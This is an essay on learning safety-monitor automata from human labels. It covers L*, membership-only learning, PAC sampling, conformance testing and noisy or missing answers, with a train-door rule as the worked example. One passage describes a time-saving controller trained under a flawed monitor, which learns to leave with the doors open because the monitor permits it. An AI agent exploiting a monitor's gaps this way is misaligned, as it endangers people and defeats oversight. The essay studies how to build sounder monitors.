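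Mäkinen and Systä are more cautious about what designers can do. They concede that answering equivalence queries and drawing enough scenarios as counterexamples can be tedious, so they also let the designer edit the diagram. Deleting a transition, for instance, has the same effect as giving a set of counterexamples. They also expect the designer to make mistakes and change her mind, so they design the tool to handle withdrawn answers.

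In a setting like this, accepting a model means roughly that it is good enough to continue with. Barcsa-Szabó and colleagues' engineers can also extend the finished model by hand. It is reasonable to ask a designer for this judgment, but an equivalence query in L* requires a stronger one, about whether the model is exactly correct. The difference matters more for a safety monitor, which may run for years without anyone looking at its automaton again.

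### Recognising a correct automaton

Recognising a correct model may be easier than writing one, so even people who can't specify a rule might be able to approve a correct model of it. They can judge single traces against a rule they couldn't define, and they can spot some mistakes in whole automata. In an example from Barcsa-Szabó and colleagues, a traffic light blinks yellow after the police interrupt its normal cycle. A second interrupt should end the blinking, but in the proposed model it does not. An engineer who notices this can answer with the counterexample "interrupt, interrupt".

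The second train hypothesis is harder to check. In its diagram, opening the doors of a moving train leads to the trap, so someone who compares it with the rule could easily conclude that the hypothesis is right. But it lacks a separate state for a standing train with open doors, and nothing in the diagram shows that this state is missing.

If the labels are correct, a wrong L* hypothesis always has too few states, so the reviewer is looking for a missing distinction like this one. To find it reliably, they would have to ask what should happen after each event in each state, and whether all the histories that lead to that state should be treated the same. That is most of the work of drawing the automaton themselves. The draft does save them from learning how to draw one, and it may remind them of cases they had forgotten.

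Reviewing also tends to get harder as learning proceeds. Anyone can reject the first hypothesis for the train, which permits everything. Later hypotheses get more of the familiar cases right, so the remaining errors are less obvious, and a mistaken "yes" ends the process. Both sides of the dispute rely on general judgement and the design of tools, not on counts of how often people approve a wrong automaton, so it is hard to say how much easier recognition is. But the argument that it is easy looks much weaker for whole automata than for single traces.

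### Learning from membership queries alone

If people can't answer equivalence queries, the simplest response is to drop them. But then no finite set of labels can identify the automaton unless the number of states is limited. Knowing the number of states makes the task finite, but not necessarily feasible. Dupont and colleagues report that Angluin (1981), in *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages*, showed that a learner who knows only the number of states can need exponentially many membership queries. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, describes the argument as one based on passwords, where a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right password.

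Suppose a machine has four commands and only one exact sequence of six commands, given straight after the machine is switched on, is dangerous. The automaton has eight states. Six record how much of the sequence has occurred so far, from none of it to the first five commands. The seventh is for traces that have departed from the sequence and can no longer become dangerous, and the eighth is the trap.

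There are 4⁶ = 4,096 candidate sequences. Suppose the learner knows all of this and only has to find the sequence. The answer "safe" rules out one candidate if the trace has six or more events, because the trace has only one beginning of length six, and none if the trace is shorter. In the worst case, the learner gets 4,095 "safe" answers before only one candidate is left. If every sequence is equally likely, it needs about 2,048 labels on average. The assistant that fills in the extensions of unsafe traces doesn't help, because there are no unsafe traces to extend until the search is over.

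Each additional event in the dangerous sequence adds only one state to the automaton but multiplies the number of candidates by four:

| Events in the dangerous sequence | States | Candidate sequences | Worst case at twenty seconds a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 64 | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 256 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 6 | 8 | 4,096 | almost 23 hours |
| 8 | 10 | 65,536 | about 364 hours |

The learner can identify the dangerous sequence from a single counterexample. It proposes the one-state automaton that permits everything. Any counterexample must begin with the dangerous sequence, so its first six events are that sequence. Angluin makes a similar observation about a secret string. If the learner proposes that the set is empty, the only possible counterexample is the secret string.

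L* would need more questions than this because it isn't given the form of the rule in advance. The general bound for Rivest and Schapire's version is eight equivalence queries and about 340 membership queries, assuming counterexamples of six events. That is still less than a tenth of 4,095.

Equivalence queries help here because of the counterexample, not the verdict on the hypothesis. If a person can accept or reject any automaton but never gives a counterexample, each rejection rules out at most one candidate, so the worst case is still 4,095 questions. One of Angluin's lower bounds covers this situation and also allows superset queries, which return safe traces that the hypothesis wrongly forbids. Each such trace also rules out at most one candidate, so these queries don't help either. The learner needs a dangerous trace that the hypothesis permits, which is probably the kind of counterexample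 people find hardest to produce.

An equivalence query helps only if the person can recall a dangerous sequence. If they can, the learner could have asked for an example of something dangerous instead. If they would recognise the sequence only on seeing it, an automaton that permits everything is unlikely to remind them of it.

Angluin proved that no algorithm can identify every deterministic finite automaton in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone, because a teacher can choose counterexamples that each rule out very few candidates. Mäkinen and Systä mention that a learner can do without membership queries if the teacher always returns the smallest counterexample, but they consider it unreasonable to expect this of a user.

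Dupont and colleagues object that the exponential bound comes from a worst-case analysis, which need not be relevant on average, and they think membership queries alone may well be sufficient in practice. This is plausible for the door rule, because both ways of breaking it show up within two events and there are only sixteen traces of that length. I expect most rules that people can state in a sentence to resemble the door rule more than the secret sequence. The bound is more worrying for accidents that require several harmless-looking steps in a particular order, since a person may not think of those and a learner is unlikely to find them by chance.

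### Starting from a representative sample

Angluin's 1981 paper also shows that a learner that begins with a representative sample of traces doesn't need equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is then polynomial in the number of states.

Sindhu and Meinke call the required sample live complete. It must contain at least one trace to each live state, which is a state from which some continuation leads to acceptance. In a safety automaton, every state except the trap is live, so the learner needs a safe trace to each safe state.

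Sindhu and Meinke also set out the algorithm, called ID, that Angluin built on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The learner takes the sample, including the empty trace, and adds every trace that extends a member of the sample by one event. It asks whether each of these is safe.
2. It looks for two sample traces that have received the same verdicts so far but behave differently after some event. If it finds such a pair, it has a new continuation that separates them, and it asks about every trace followed by that continuation.
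3. When no such pair remains, each distinct set of verdicts becomes a state, and the one-event extensions provide the transitions.

A live-complete sample reaches every live state, so ID, unlike L*, doesn't need to search for missing states. Given such a sample, ID always returns the smallest correct automaton.

For the train, the empty trace, "start" and "open" are a sufficient sample. When the assistant fills in the extensions of unsafe traces, ID needs labels for 29 traces, which are the 27 that the person labelled for L* plus the two counterexamples. The person has already confirmed the three traces in the sample, so 26 questions remain. Nobody has to think of "start, open" or "open, start", because both come up as ordinary questions in the first round.

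Haneef and Sindhu (2022), in *DLIQ*, give the number of labels ID needs as O(|Σ| · |P| · N), where |P| is the number of traces in the sample and N is the number of states. In the six-command example, a suitable sample has seven traces: the first five commands of the dangerous sequence, all the prefixes of that trace, and one trace that departs from the sequence. With their extensions, there are 29 traces. The learner needs at most seven continuations to tell the states apart, so it needs at most 203 labels instead of the 4,095. It finds the dangerous sequence in the first round, when it tries each of the four commands after the five-command trace.

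A sample like this is useful only because somebody already knew how to come within one step of an accident, which is most of what the learner has to find out. Five commands picked at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right ones.

A sample's completeness is also difficult to judge because it depends on the states the learner is trying to discover. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a user's initial scenarios are sufficient. They suggest a partial check for systems that should never get stuck. If the learned model contains a state with no permitted next event, the program can ask the user what might happen there. This would catch a scenario that stops too early, but not the missing near miss in the six-command example. Without that near miss, the learner could propose an automaton that permits everything and therefore never gets stuck.

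A person who provides the sample should therefore include near misses as well as typical behaviour. These are easy to think of for the train. "Start" and "open" are both safe, happen on every journey, and are each one event away from breaking the rule. Near misses are much harder to provide for an accident that nobody has imagined.

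## Replacing the equivalence query with sampled or systematic tests

People who can't judge a whole automaton can still judge a single trace. The learner runs a trace through the hypothesis, asks the person to label the same trace, and compares the two labels. If they differ, the trace is a counterexample, and L* treats it like any other. If they agree, the learner tries another trace. This replaces one hard question with many easy ones, and the number of questions depends on which traces the learner tries and when it stops. The learner can draw traces at random until a large error has become unlikely, or work through a list that rules out every error up to a certain complexity.

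### Angluin's sampled check

The random check that Angluin suggested for domain experts needs a probability distribution D over traces, such as "ten events, each chosen uniformly". The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the person about a trace drawn from D. Two further numbers set the standard: ε is the largest error we will tolerate, and δ is the risk we will take of accepting something worse. For its i-th hypothesis, the learner draws

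r_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

traces, rounded up to a whole number, and the person labels them one by one. The learner accepts the hypothesis if every label agrees with it.

This gives a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never accepts a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the i-th hypothesis is bad, meaning that its error exceeds ε. A random trace then agrees with it with probability less than 1 − ε.
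2. The draws are independent, so all r_i traces agree with probability less than (1 − ε)^r_i. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−ε·r_i).
3. Substituting the formula for r_i turns this into δ/2^i.
4. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is known as the union bound. The chance of ever accepting a bad hypothesis is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ.

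The term i ln 2 makes each check stricter than the one before, because every new hypothesis is another chance to accept a bad one. The learner also has to draw fresh traces for each check. L* may have built the new hypothesis to fit the old traces, so agreement with them would be weak evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

The later papers *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) use the same formula for automata, although in the 2015 paper δ is the confidence instead of the risk, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/(1 − δ)). *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) also replaces the equivalence query with random sequences, for a learner whose other queries are about preferences.

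### Where the person's labels go

For the train's door rule, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives at most 369 labels for the first hypothesis, 439 for the second and 508 for the third. The first two checks fail, so they end at the first disagreement. The first hypothesis permits everything, but three quarters of random ten-event traces are unsafe, so the first or second label will probably refute it. The second hypothesis, which lets the train leave with its doors open, gives the wrong verdict on 18% of these traces, so refuting it takes five or six labels on average. The third hypothesis is correct, so the person has to label all 508 traces.

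L* needed 27 membership queries to find this automaton, so the 508 test traces account for about 95% of the labels. At twenty seconds a label, the membership queries take nine minutes and the tests take almost three hours. The test traces are also longer. Even stopping at the first unsafe event in each trace, the person would read about 3,200 events, compared with at most 81 for the membership queries.

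An assistant that applies the rule that every extension of an unsafe trace is also unsafe reduces the person's work slightly. By the third check, the learner has recorded six unsafe traces, and 19% of random ten-event traces begin with one of them. The assistant can label those itself, which leaves about 413 for the person to label.

Testing only once also saves labels. Roy and Huang finish refining their hypothesis and freeze it before testing, so they don't have to divide δ among several checks. With the same ε and δ, 300 labels are enough. But if the hypothesis fails and the learner revises it, the next check adds another chance of error and needs a larger sample to keep the total risk at δ.

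Lowering the allowed error rate ε requires far more labels than lowering the risk δ. For the third train hypothesis, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of labels from 508 to 899, while lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 508 to 5,076, or about 28 hours of work. A person with one hour can give about 180 labels. After the membership queries and the failed checks, perhaps 145 remain for the final check, which is enough for an ε of about 3.5%.

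### Rare violations and a changing agent

An error rate of 1% can still allow serious accidents. Suppose a hypothesis permits a violation that occurs in one of every thousand traces drawn from D. The chance that all 508 traces miss it is 0.999^508, or about 60%. To catch it with 95% probability, the person would have to label 2,995 traces, which would take nearly 17 hours. The guarantee holds even if the sample misses the violation, because an error of 0.1% is within the 1% limit.

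This tolerance also makes sampling efficient on problems that are hard to solve exactly. In Angluin's example of a secret binary string of length n, a learner that may propose only single strings can need 2^n − 1 equivalence queries, but the number of random samples needed for a PAC guarantee grows only linearly with n. If the secret string never appears in the sample, the learner may return any other string it hasn't seen, because the two strings are then unlikely to have a high combined probability. Similarly, if D consists of random six-command traces, an automaton that permits everything meets the 1% standard for the machine with the dangerous six-command sequence.

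The guarantee also applies only to D, and the agent that the rule is meant to constrain may produce a quite different distribution of traces. Suppose the second train hypothesis becomes the monitor for a controller trained to save time. The monitor allows the train to leave before the doors have closed, which saves a few seconds at every station. Training rewards this shortcut, so a violation that was rare in the test sample may happen at every stop. This is worse than an ordinary change in use, because optimisation favours time-saving behaviour that the rule should forbid but doesn't.

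Finally, the error measure still counts needless prohibitions and unsafe permissions together. To measure unsafe permissions separately, the learner can discard the random traces that the hypothesis forbids and ask the person to label only those it permits. This is a sampled version of the subset query, and ε then limits the proportion of permitted traces that are unsafe. A separate sample of forbidden traces can measure needless prohibitions, for which the person can accept a higher error rate.

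### Choosing the traces

Uniformly random traces are the easiest to generate, but long ones are surprisingly poor tests of a safety automaton. The following figures are for the second train hypothesis:

| Events per trace | Safe traces | Hypothesis gives the wrong verdict | Unsafe traces among those it permits | First unsafe event differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 25% | 18% | 42% | 38% |
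| 20 | 5% | 11% | 68% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 94% | 50% |

With fifty events, something has almost certainly gone wrong by the end of the trace. Even a train that left with its doors open has probably also opened them while moving, which the hypothesis does forbid. Both verdicts are therefore "unsafe", and the disagreement disappears. At 0.7%, the error is below the 1% limit, so the guarantee would allow the learner to accept an automaton that lets the train leave with its doors open. (A check of 439 traces would still expose the mistake about 96% of the time.)

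The last two columns show two ways to avoid this problem. If the person labels only traces that the hypothesis permits, nearly every label exposes the mistake. Alternatively, the person can mark the first unsafe event in each trace, and the learner can compare it with the event at which the hypothesis first rejects. These events differ in half of the fifty-event traces. Marking the event takes a little more effort than saying "unsafe", but it seems well worth it.

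Larger alphabets make uniform traces even less useful. If three quarters of the events are forbidden in every safe state, 6% of random traces are still safe after two events, and 0.1% after five. The check then mostly tests the first two or three events.

Recorded demonstrations avoid this problem because they follow realistic sequences of events. If we trust the people who drove the train, we can also treat every recorded journey as safe without asking anyone to label it, and a program can run thousands of them through the hypothesis. Any journey the hypothesis rejects is a counterexample. But safe recordings can only reveal cases where the hypothesis forbids something safe. The second train hypothesis never rejects a safe trace, so safe journeys cannot refute it, however many we test.

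A third source is the agent's own rollouts, which are records of what it does when it runs. They come from the distribution that matters most. However, an agent that runs under the monitor never produces a trace that the hypothesis forbids, so its rollouts can only reveal errors where the hypothesis permits something unsafe. Further training also changes the agent's distribution, so a new guarantee then requires a new sample.

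In some of Roy and Huang's experiments, which used a simulated teacher that knew the target formula, the learner stopped early and returned a wrong formula. They tested whether random samples would expose the error. When any sequence of events was possible, random traces with an average length of five exposed 38 of 44 wrong results within 30 tests, and all 44 within 60. In four simulated environments, rollouts with randomly chosen actions exposed only 3 of 135 wrong results within 60 tests and 21 within 300. Those 21 included all 15 wrong results in two small grid worlds with a locked door, 6 of 105 in an office world, and none of 15 in a taxi simulation.

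The wrong formulas that survived had an estimated error of at most 0.2%, so the sampled check's guarantee held. But they differed from the target on traces that could occur. Random actions probably reach the relevant situations too rarely, while an agent with a goal might reach them constantly. Many of these targets also required something to happen eventually, so the exact figures may not apply to safety automata.

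We can also choose traces that are likely to end in danger. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019) did this for two simulated trucks, one following the other. They first learned an approximate automaton of the trucks' behaviour from about 260,000 tests, of which 2,841 ended in a collision. They then used the automaton to generate new traces, each of which began with random commands, continued to a randomly chosen state and ended with commands that should cause a crash. A neural network trained to predict crashes on 200,000 purely random traces was wrong on 7.23% of the test cases, compared with 5.22% when it was trained on only 500 of the crash-directed traces.

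This comparison somewhat favours the directed traces because the same method generated the test cases. The experiment also trained a predictor rather than checking a hypothesis, and a simulator supplied the labels. Still, it suggests that a few hundred well-chosen traces can be more useful than many thousands of random ones when accidents are rare. However, directed traces don't come from D, so they can't support a PAC guarantee for D. A sensible compromise is to look for counterexamples with directed traces first and start random testing only when those traces find no more.

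### Testing every automaton up to a given size

Software testers have a more systematic substitute, called conformance testing, which checks whether a system that they can run but not inspect behaves like a given automaton. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits the classic technique, the W-method, to Chow and Vasilevskii. It generates a finite list of tests from the hypothesis. As Catshoek (2021), in *Exploiting structure in counterexamples to speed up equivalence checking*, describes it, each test has three parts:

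- an access trace, which leads to one of the states of the hypothesis
- a middle part, which runs through all sequences of events up to a certain length
- a continuation from a set that separates every pair of states in the hypothesis

If the middle part contains up to k + 1 events, the list is what Kruger and colleagues call k-complete, which means that any target that passes every test and has at most k more states than the hypothesis must be equivalent to it. The continuations distinguish the hypothesis's states from one another. Up to k events in the middle part allow differences caused by hidden states to appear, and one more event checks where each transition leads. The guarantee needs a limit like k because no finite list of tests can rule out every larger automaton.

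For the third train hypothesis, the tests for k = 0 contain no new questions, because the observation table already holds all the answers. So if we knew that the door rule had only four states, L* could stop there. But the second hypothesis, which is wrong, also passes its own tests for k = 0. It fails with k = 1, because the middle part then includes "open, start".

The number of tests grows as n²|Σ|^(k+1), where n is the number of states in the hypothesis and |Σ| is the number of events. The access traces and the continuations each contribute a factor of n, and the middle part contributes |Σ|^(k+1). The next table compares the train example with a larger rule that has ten states, including the trap, and twenty events, five of which are permitted in each safe state. The label counts exclude answers the learner already has and extensions of unsafe traces, and they assume five continuations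 for the larger rule.

| k | Train: n²\|Σ\|^(k+1) | Train: new labels | Larger rule: n²\|Σ\|^(k+1) | Larger rule: new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 256 | 72 | 40,000 | about 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 320 | 800,000 | about 9,000 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 1,168 | 16,000,000 | about 46,000 |

For the train, the systematic check compares well with sampling. With k = 2, the person gives 320 labels instead of 508, reads no trace longer than five events, and gets an exact result if the true rule has at most six states. That is a reasonable amount of work for a person, but for the larger rule, at twenty seconds a label, k = 1 takes more than eight hours and k = 2 takes about fifty hours.

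The person also has to choose k, and there is no good way to do so, because the test is meant to find the missing states and nobody knows how many states their own intention has. A software tester doesn't know this number either, but can keep raising k as long as there is machine time. Aichernig and colleagues point out that even for software, the W-method needs too many tests for the time available in practice, and that testers often prefer randomised methods that find counterexamples quickly.

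### Making systematic tests cheaper

Recent work reduces the number or length of the tests while keeping the guarantee. Kruger and colleagues proved that if errors are permanent, as in a safety automaton, a tester can cut each test off right after the first error that the hypothesis predicts, and the tests are still complete for systems of this kind. In their small model of a network protocol, this shortens seven tests from two or three events to one or two. If the tester also has a complete and correct specification of which traces cause errors, only one test remains.

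A person could supply part of such a specification in a sentence, such as "never open the doors while the train is moving". The learner would then skip every test whose result follows from that sentence. But the sentence may be wrong. Kruger and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by redirecting four transitions in correct specifications of network protocols. A learner that relied on the damaged specification's prohibitions returned a wrong model in 56% of runs. One that also relied on its permissions returned a wrong model in every run. When the specification's prohibitions were correct but incomplete, the first learner made no errors, but the second was again wrong in every run.

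Kruger and colleagues proved that a learner that trusts only the prohibitions still agrees with the target on every trace that the specification allows, so its only possible mistakes are needless prohibitions. It therefore seems fairly safe to let people give fewer labels by saying what is always forbidden, but much less safe to let them say that everything else is allowed.

*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) instead uses a smaller alphabet in the middle part of the W-method, where events serve only to reach states that the hypothesis lacks. This shrinks the fastest-growing term. With twenty events and k = 2, there are 20³ = 8,000 middle parts of the longest length. If five events were enough for the two steps that look for hidden states, there would be 20 × 5² = 500. For a person's rule, though, somebody would have to justify leaving out the other fifteen events,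 because the tests would miss a hidden state that only one of them can reach.

Another way to save effort is to try the most promising tests first. Catshoek generated new tests from patterns in earlier counterexamples and returned to the W-method only when these tests found nothing. On a set of benchmark programs, the learner found up to 26 times as many states in the same time as it did with the W-method alone. This can work in the train example because swapping the two events of the first counterexample, "start, open", gives the second, "open, start". But it shortens only the checks that find a counterexample, because the learner still has to run the complete list of tests once the hypothesis is right.

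We can also check the hypothesis against rules that the person already knows. In black-box checking, a program searches the hypothesis for a trace that breaks a written requirement, which needs no labels, and then tries that trace on the real system. If the system behaves differently from the hypothesis, the trace is a counterexample. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) added a second search with a stricter requirement, which finds more traces to try and postpones the slow equivalence test. This made black-box checking up to 66% faster on a model of an automatic car transmission.

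A human teacher takes the place of the system. Suppose the teacher writes the requirement that a train must never start with its doors open. The program finds that the second hypothesis allows "open, start", and the teacher confirms that this trace is unsafe, so the learner gets its counterexample after one label. A requirement that is too strict does no harm, because the teacher still judges each trace. But this method only finds errors that violate a requirement somebody has thought to write.

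### Leaving the hypothesis in use until someone reports an error

The last option is to skip the final check and use the hypothesis until it makes a wrong prediction, which then serves as a counterexample. Angluin mentions a supporting result by Nick Littlestone. In certain circumstances, an algorithm that learns from equivalence queries can be converted into one that predicts labels one at a time and learns from its errors, and vice versa.

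L* limits the number of errors a person has to report. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so learning a ten-state rule takes at most nine error reports, however long the system runs. The person answers a few membership queries after each report and never has to label hundreds of traces that only confirm the current hypothesis. The bound holds only if the labels are correct and the person's intention doesn't change. Unreported errors don't count towards it and can recur indefinitely.

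The obvious objection is that the errors now happen in the real world, and ordinary use mostly reveals needless prohibitions. Nobody has a reason to complain about the second train hypothesis until a train leaves with its doors open, and perhaps not even then if nobody is hurt.

A learner that errs only by forbidding too much would be better. Angluin describes one for logical formulas in which every clause contains at most k conditions. It starts with the strictest formula, which includes every possible clause, and whenever it wrongly rejects an example, it removes the clauses that the example violates. It never accepts anything that the target rejects, so users would only have to report needless prohibitions.

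This doesn't carry over to safety automata of unlimited size. If nobody has confirmed a trace as safe, either directly or as the beginning of a longer safe trace, some automaton agrees with all the labels so far and still forbids it. A learner that never risked permitting an unsafe trace would therefore have to forbid every unconfirmed trace, so it could not generalise. A limit on the number of states rules out some of these automata, but as with the W-method, somebody has to know the limit.

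A supervised trial is more practical. The system runs where a person can intervene, on a test track or in a simulator, and the supervisor reports every wrong decision. This is Angluin's sampled check with actual use as the distribution D. If the hypothesis stays fixed and 300 independent journeys pass without an error, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of journeys of this kind contain an error. The supervisor has to watch for wrong permissions as carefully as for wrong prohibitions, and the trial has to start again if the controller learns to drive differently.

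## Theory of wrong, missing and changed answers

L* treats every label as correct. People sometimes mislabel a trace, decline to label it or change their minds. Even one wrong label can make the learned automaton useless.

### One wrong label

Suppose the person labels the train's traces as before, but wrongly calls "start, stop, open" unsafe. This question comes up in the second round, when the table has two columns. The row for "start, stop" should be + and +, like the row for the empty trace. With the wrong label it is + and −, the same as the row for "start". So in the hypothesis, a moving train keeps moving after a stop command.

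The table does not reveal the mistake, because it is still closed and consistent. The next counterexample, "open, start", adds the missing state for open doors, but the rows for "start, stop" and "start" remain equal even in the final table. The person answered 26 of the 27 questions correctly, yet the resulting four-state automaton keeps the doors closed forever after the first start and misclassifies roughly 8% of random ten-event traces.

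The assistant that labels all extensions of unsafe traces as unsafe makes this harder to discover. Calling "start, stop, open, close" safe would contradict the person's earlier answer, but the assistant has already labelled this trace unsafe, so the person is never asked about it. A recording of an ordinary journey would expose the contradiction, so it's worth checking the "unsafe" labels against any existing recordings.

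Other test traces can also refute the hypothesis, but they don't show which label was wrong. If the person correctly calls "start, stop, close, open" safe, the learner can fit both answers only by giving "start, stop" its own state. If all further labels are right, it ends up with seven states and a rule that is correct except that it forbids opening the doors straight after a journey of exactly one start and one stop.

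Wrongly calling an unsafe sequence safe is more dangerous than the opposite error and probably less visible. If the person calls "start, start, open" safe, a second start command takes the automaton back to "stopped, doors closed", and the monitor then lets the doors open on a moving train.

### Asking again

If each label independently has a 5% chance of being a slip, all 27 answers are right with probability 0.95^27, or about 25%. One slip is enough to spoil the result, because an L* hypothesis agrees with every entry in its table, including the wrong ones. The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times.

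If the person labels each trace three times and the learner takes the majority, a verdict is wrong only when at least two of the three labels are wrong. This happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%, so all 27 verdicts are right about 82% of the time. This method requires 81 labels. The learner can get the same reliability with about 57 by asking for a third label only when the first two differ.

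The next table adds the larger rule with ten states and twenty events, for which the person has to answer about 360 questions.

| Labels per trace | Door rule: labels | Door rule: all verdicts right | Larger rule: labels | Larger rule: all verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 25% | 360 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 81 | 82% | 1,080 | 7% |
| 5 | 135 | 97% | 1,800 | 66% |
| 7 | 189 | 99.5% | 2,520 | 93% |

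The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, which a machine can handle easily. But giving seven labels per trace on the larger rule would take a person 14 hours.

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, credit the general version of this technique to Yasubumi Sakakibara. In his model, each answer is wrong with some probability, independently of earlier answers to the same question, so repeating questions lets any query algorithm succeed with high probability. They find the model reasonable for answers sent through a noisy medium. But a person who remembers their previous answer will tend to repeat it, so the repeated questions should at least be spread out among other questions.

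Repeating a question doesn't help against a stable misconception. Someone who believes that a guard must release the doors after every stop will call "start, stop, open" unsafe all three times they are asked, and the learner will build a wrong automaton from unanimous answers. Asking several people helps if they don't share the misconception, but three drivers who learned from the same faulty manual will give the same wrong answer.

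When a person changes their mind, the latest answer should count. If they now call "start, stop, open" safe, under a majority vote two old answers would override the correction. In the train example, this correction needs no new questions, because changing that one entry in the final table gives the right automaton. Other corrections can require new questions, and some tools for engineers let the user go back to an earlier answer for this reason. The learner can't distinguish a slip from a change of mind using only two conflicting labels, so it should probably show the person both and ask which one is correct.

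### Errors that stay the same

Answers are persistent if the same question always gets the same answer. Persistent errors are harder to deal with than fresh ones. A person who always wrongly calls "start, stop, open" unsafe gives the same answers as a truthful person whose rule has that exception, so membership queries alone cannot distinguish the two, however many the learner asks. The learner needs a further assumption or another source of evidence.

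Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1995 that if the errors are random, a learner can exploit groups of related questions, much as an error-correcting code does. Angluin and colleagues describe the result as a polynomial-time algorithm that learns finite automata from membership queries despite high rates of persistent random error. But the algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the uniform distribution, which is a poor standard for a safety automaton. For the train, for example, an automaton that forbids everything is 99.96% accurate on random fifty-event traces.

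*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) tests the version of L* that replaces equivalence queries with random samples. It corrupts the behaviour of a known automaton in several ways and checks whether the learned automaton is closer to the original than the corrupted device was. L* did well when a random process had produced the noise and poorly when the noise was structured. This is somewhat reassuring about slips, because L* can smooth out errors as well as spread them. But being closer to the original is a much weaker standard than being correct, and a misconception about doors and guards looks more like structured noise.

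Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose which traces get wrong answers, without assuming that errors are random. The answers are persistent. The only limit is that the number of affected traces plus their total length can't exceed a bound L, so a wrong answer about "start, stop, open" uses four units of L, one for the trace and three for its length. They assume that the teacher always answers equivalence queries correctly. Under these conditions, finite automata remain learnable in time polynomial in L and the usual quantities.

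The method wraps around an ordinary learner such as L*:

1. The learner keeps a permanent list of counterexamples with their correct labels, and looks there before asking a membership query.
2. If a new counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, that answer was a lie. The learner restarts from scratch, keeping only the list.
3. It can never hear the same lie again, so the number of restarts is at most the number of lies.

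The adversary could try to hide the lies by choosing counterexamples other than the mislabelled traces. The learner would then move towards an automaton for the true rule with the lies as exceptions, and once it got there, the mislabelled traces would be the only counterexamples left. The proof works because adding a finite list of exceptions to an automaton increases its size only polynomially. For the train with one lie, the automaton with the exception has eight states, one more than before, because here no assistant extends the wrong label to longer traces. With eight states, the main term of Rivest and Schapire's bound rises from 80 questions to 320.

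This is a strong theorem, but it relies on equivalence queries, the kind people are least able to answer. If the same person labels random test traces instead, their misconception affects the tests as well as the observation table. It would be safer to take the counterexamples from another source, such as recordings, a simulator or a second person.

Where errors fall also matters. Angluin and colleagues recount an attempt by Kevin Lang and Eric Baum to train a recogniser of handwritten digits with membership queries. People were asked to label blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. Avrim Blum and co-authors later modelled this problem by assuming that answers may be wrong or missing near the boundary of the concept, but that the learner is never tested on examples from there. They proved that some geometric concepts and logical formulas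 can be learned under these conditions.

Safety automata fit that model badly. Traces have no natural distance, but if we count added and deleted events, "start, stop, open" is one event away from the unsafe "start, open". L* has to ask about such near neighbours because they distinguish one state from another. An agent that skips steps to save time will also operate close to the boundary, so we can't assume that the difficult traces never occur.

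### Learners that accept "don't know"

A person who isn't sure can say so instead of guessing, provided that the learner can use the answer. Angluin and colleagues consider the crudest approach, which is to split the learner into two copies at every "don't know", one assuming "safe" and the other "unsafe". If the original learner needs m queries and ℓ of them get no answer, the copies together need at most

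2^ℓ(m − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1

queries. The train needs 30 queries, counting the three equivalence queries. With one missing answer the bound is 60, with five it is 836, and with ten it is 21,513. For some artificial classes of concepts, growth of this kind is unavoidable. Automata are easier, because a learner that tolerates lies can replace each "don't know" with an arbitrary guess and let the counterexamples correct it. But that method's cost also depends on L, so it helps only if the person is unsure about a limited number of traces.

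The teacher's uncertainty often covers a whole category of traces. Researchers then have the learner look for a separating automaton, which must accept every trace in one set chosen by the teacher, reject every trace in another, and may do either with the rest. The learner looks for one with as few states as possible. A validity query replaces the equivalence query and checks only whether the hypothesis respects the two sets, so a counterexample always has a definite label.

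*Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*, by Grinchtein and Leucker, is an early study of this setting. Leucker and Neider surveyed and improved the available methods in 2012. Laumen's seminar slides, *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (2025), explain Leucker and Neider's approach. Two rows of the table look similar if their blanks could be filled in to make them equal. Once every lower row looks similar to an upper row, and similar upper rows stay similar after each event, the learner passes the labels to a constraint solver, which searches for the smallest automaton that fits them. Leucker and Neider didn't implement the method or measure its speed.

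*Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023) presents a learner that uses a solver to fill in the blanks in its table so that the table becomes closed and all its upper rows differ. If no filling works, the upper part lacks a state, but the learner cannot tell which lower row to move up because of the blanks. It makes a copy of the table for each candidate row and works through the copies in turn. This always leads to a smallest automaton that agrees with the teacher, but the list of copies gets long. A table in Laumen's slides gives mean learning times of about 0.1 seconds for automata with five states, 98 seconds for ten and 25 minutes for eleven.

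The L#-based learner that Laumen and colleagues published in 2026 avoids these copies. Like L#, it stores the answers in an observation tree, but it also keeps a lower bound n on the number of states. When no useful membership queries remain, it uses the solver to look for an automaton with n states that fits every definite answer. If one exists, the learner submits it to a validity query. If none exists, it raises n by one. Because n rises only when n states are provably too few, the automaton that passes the validity query is as small as possible.

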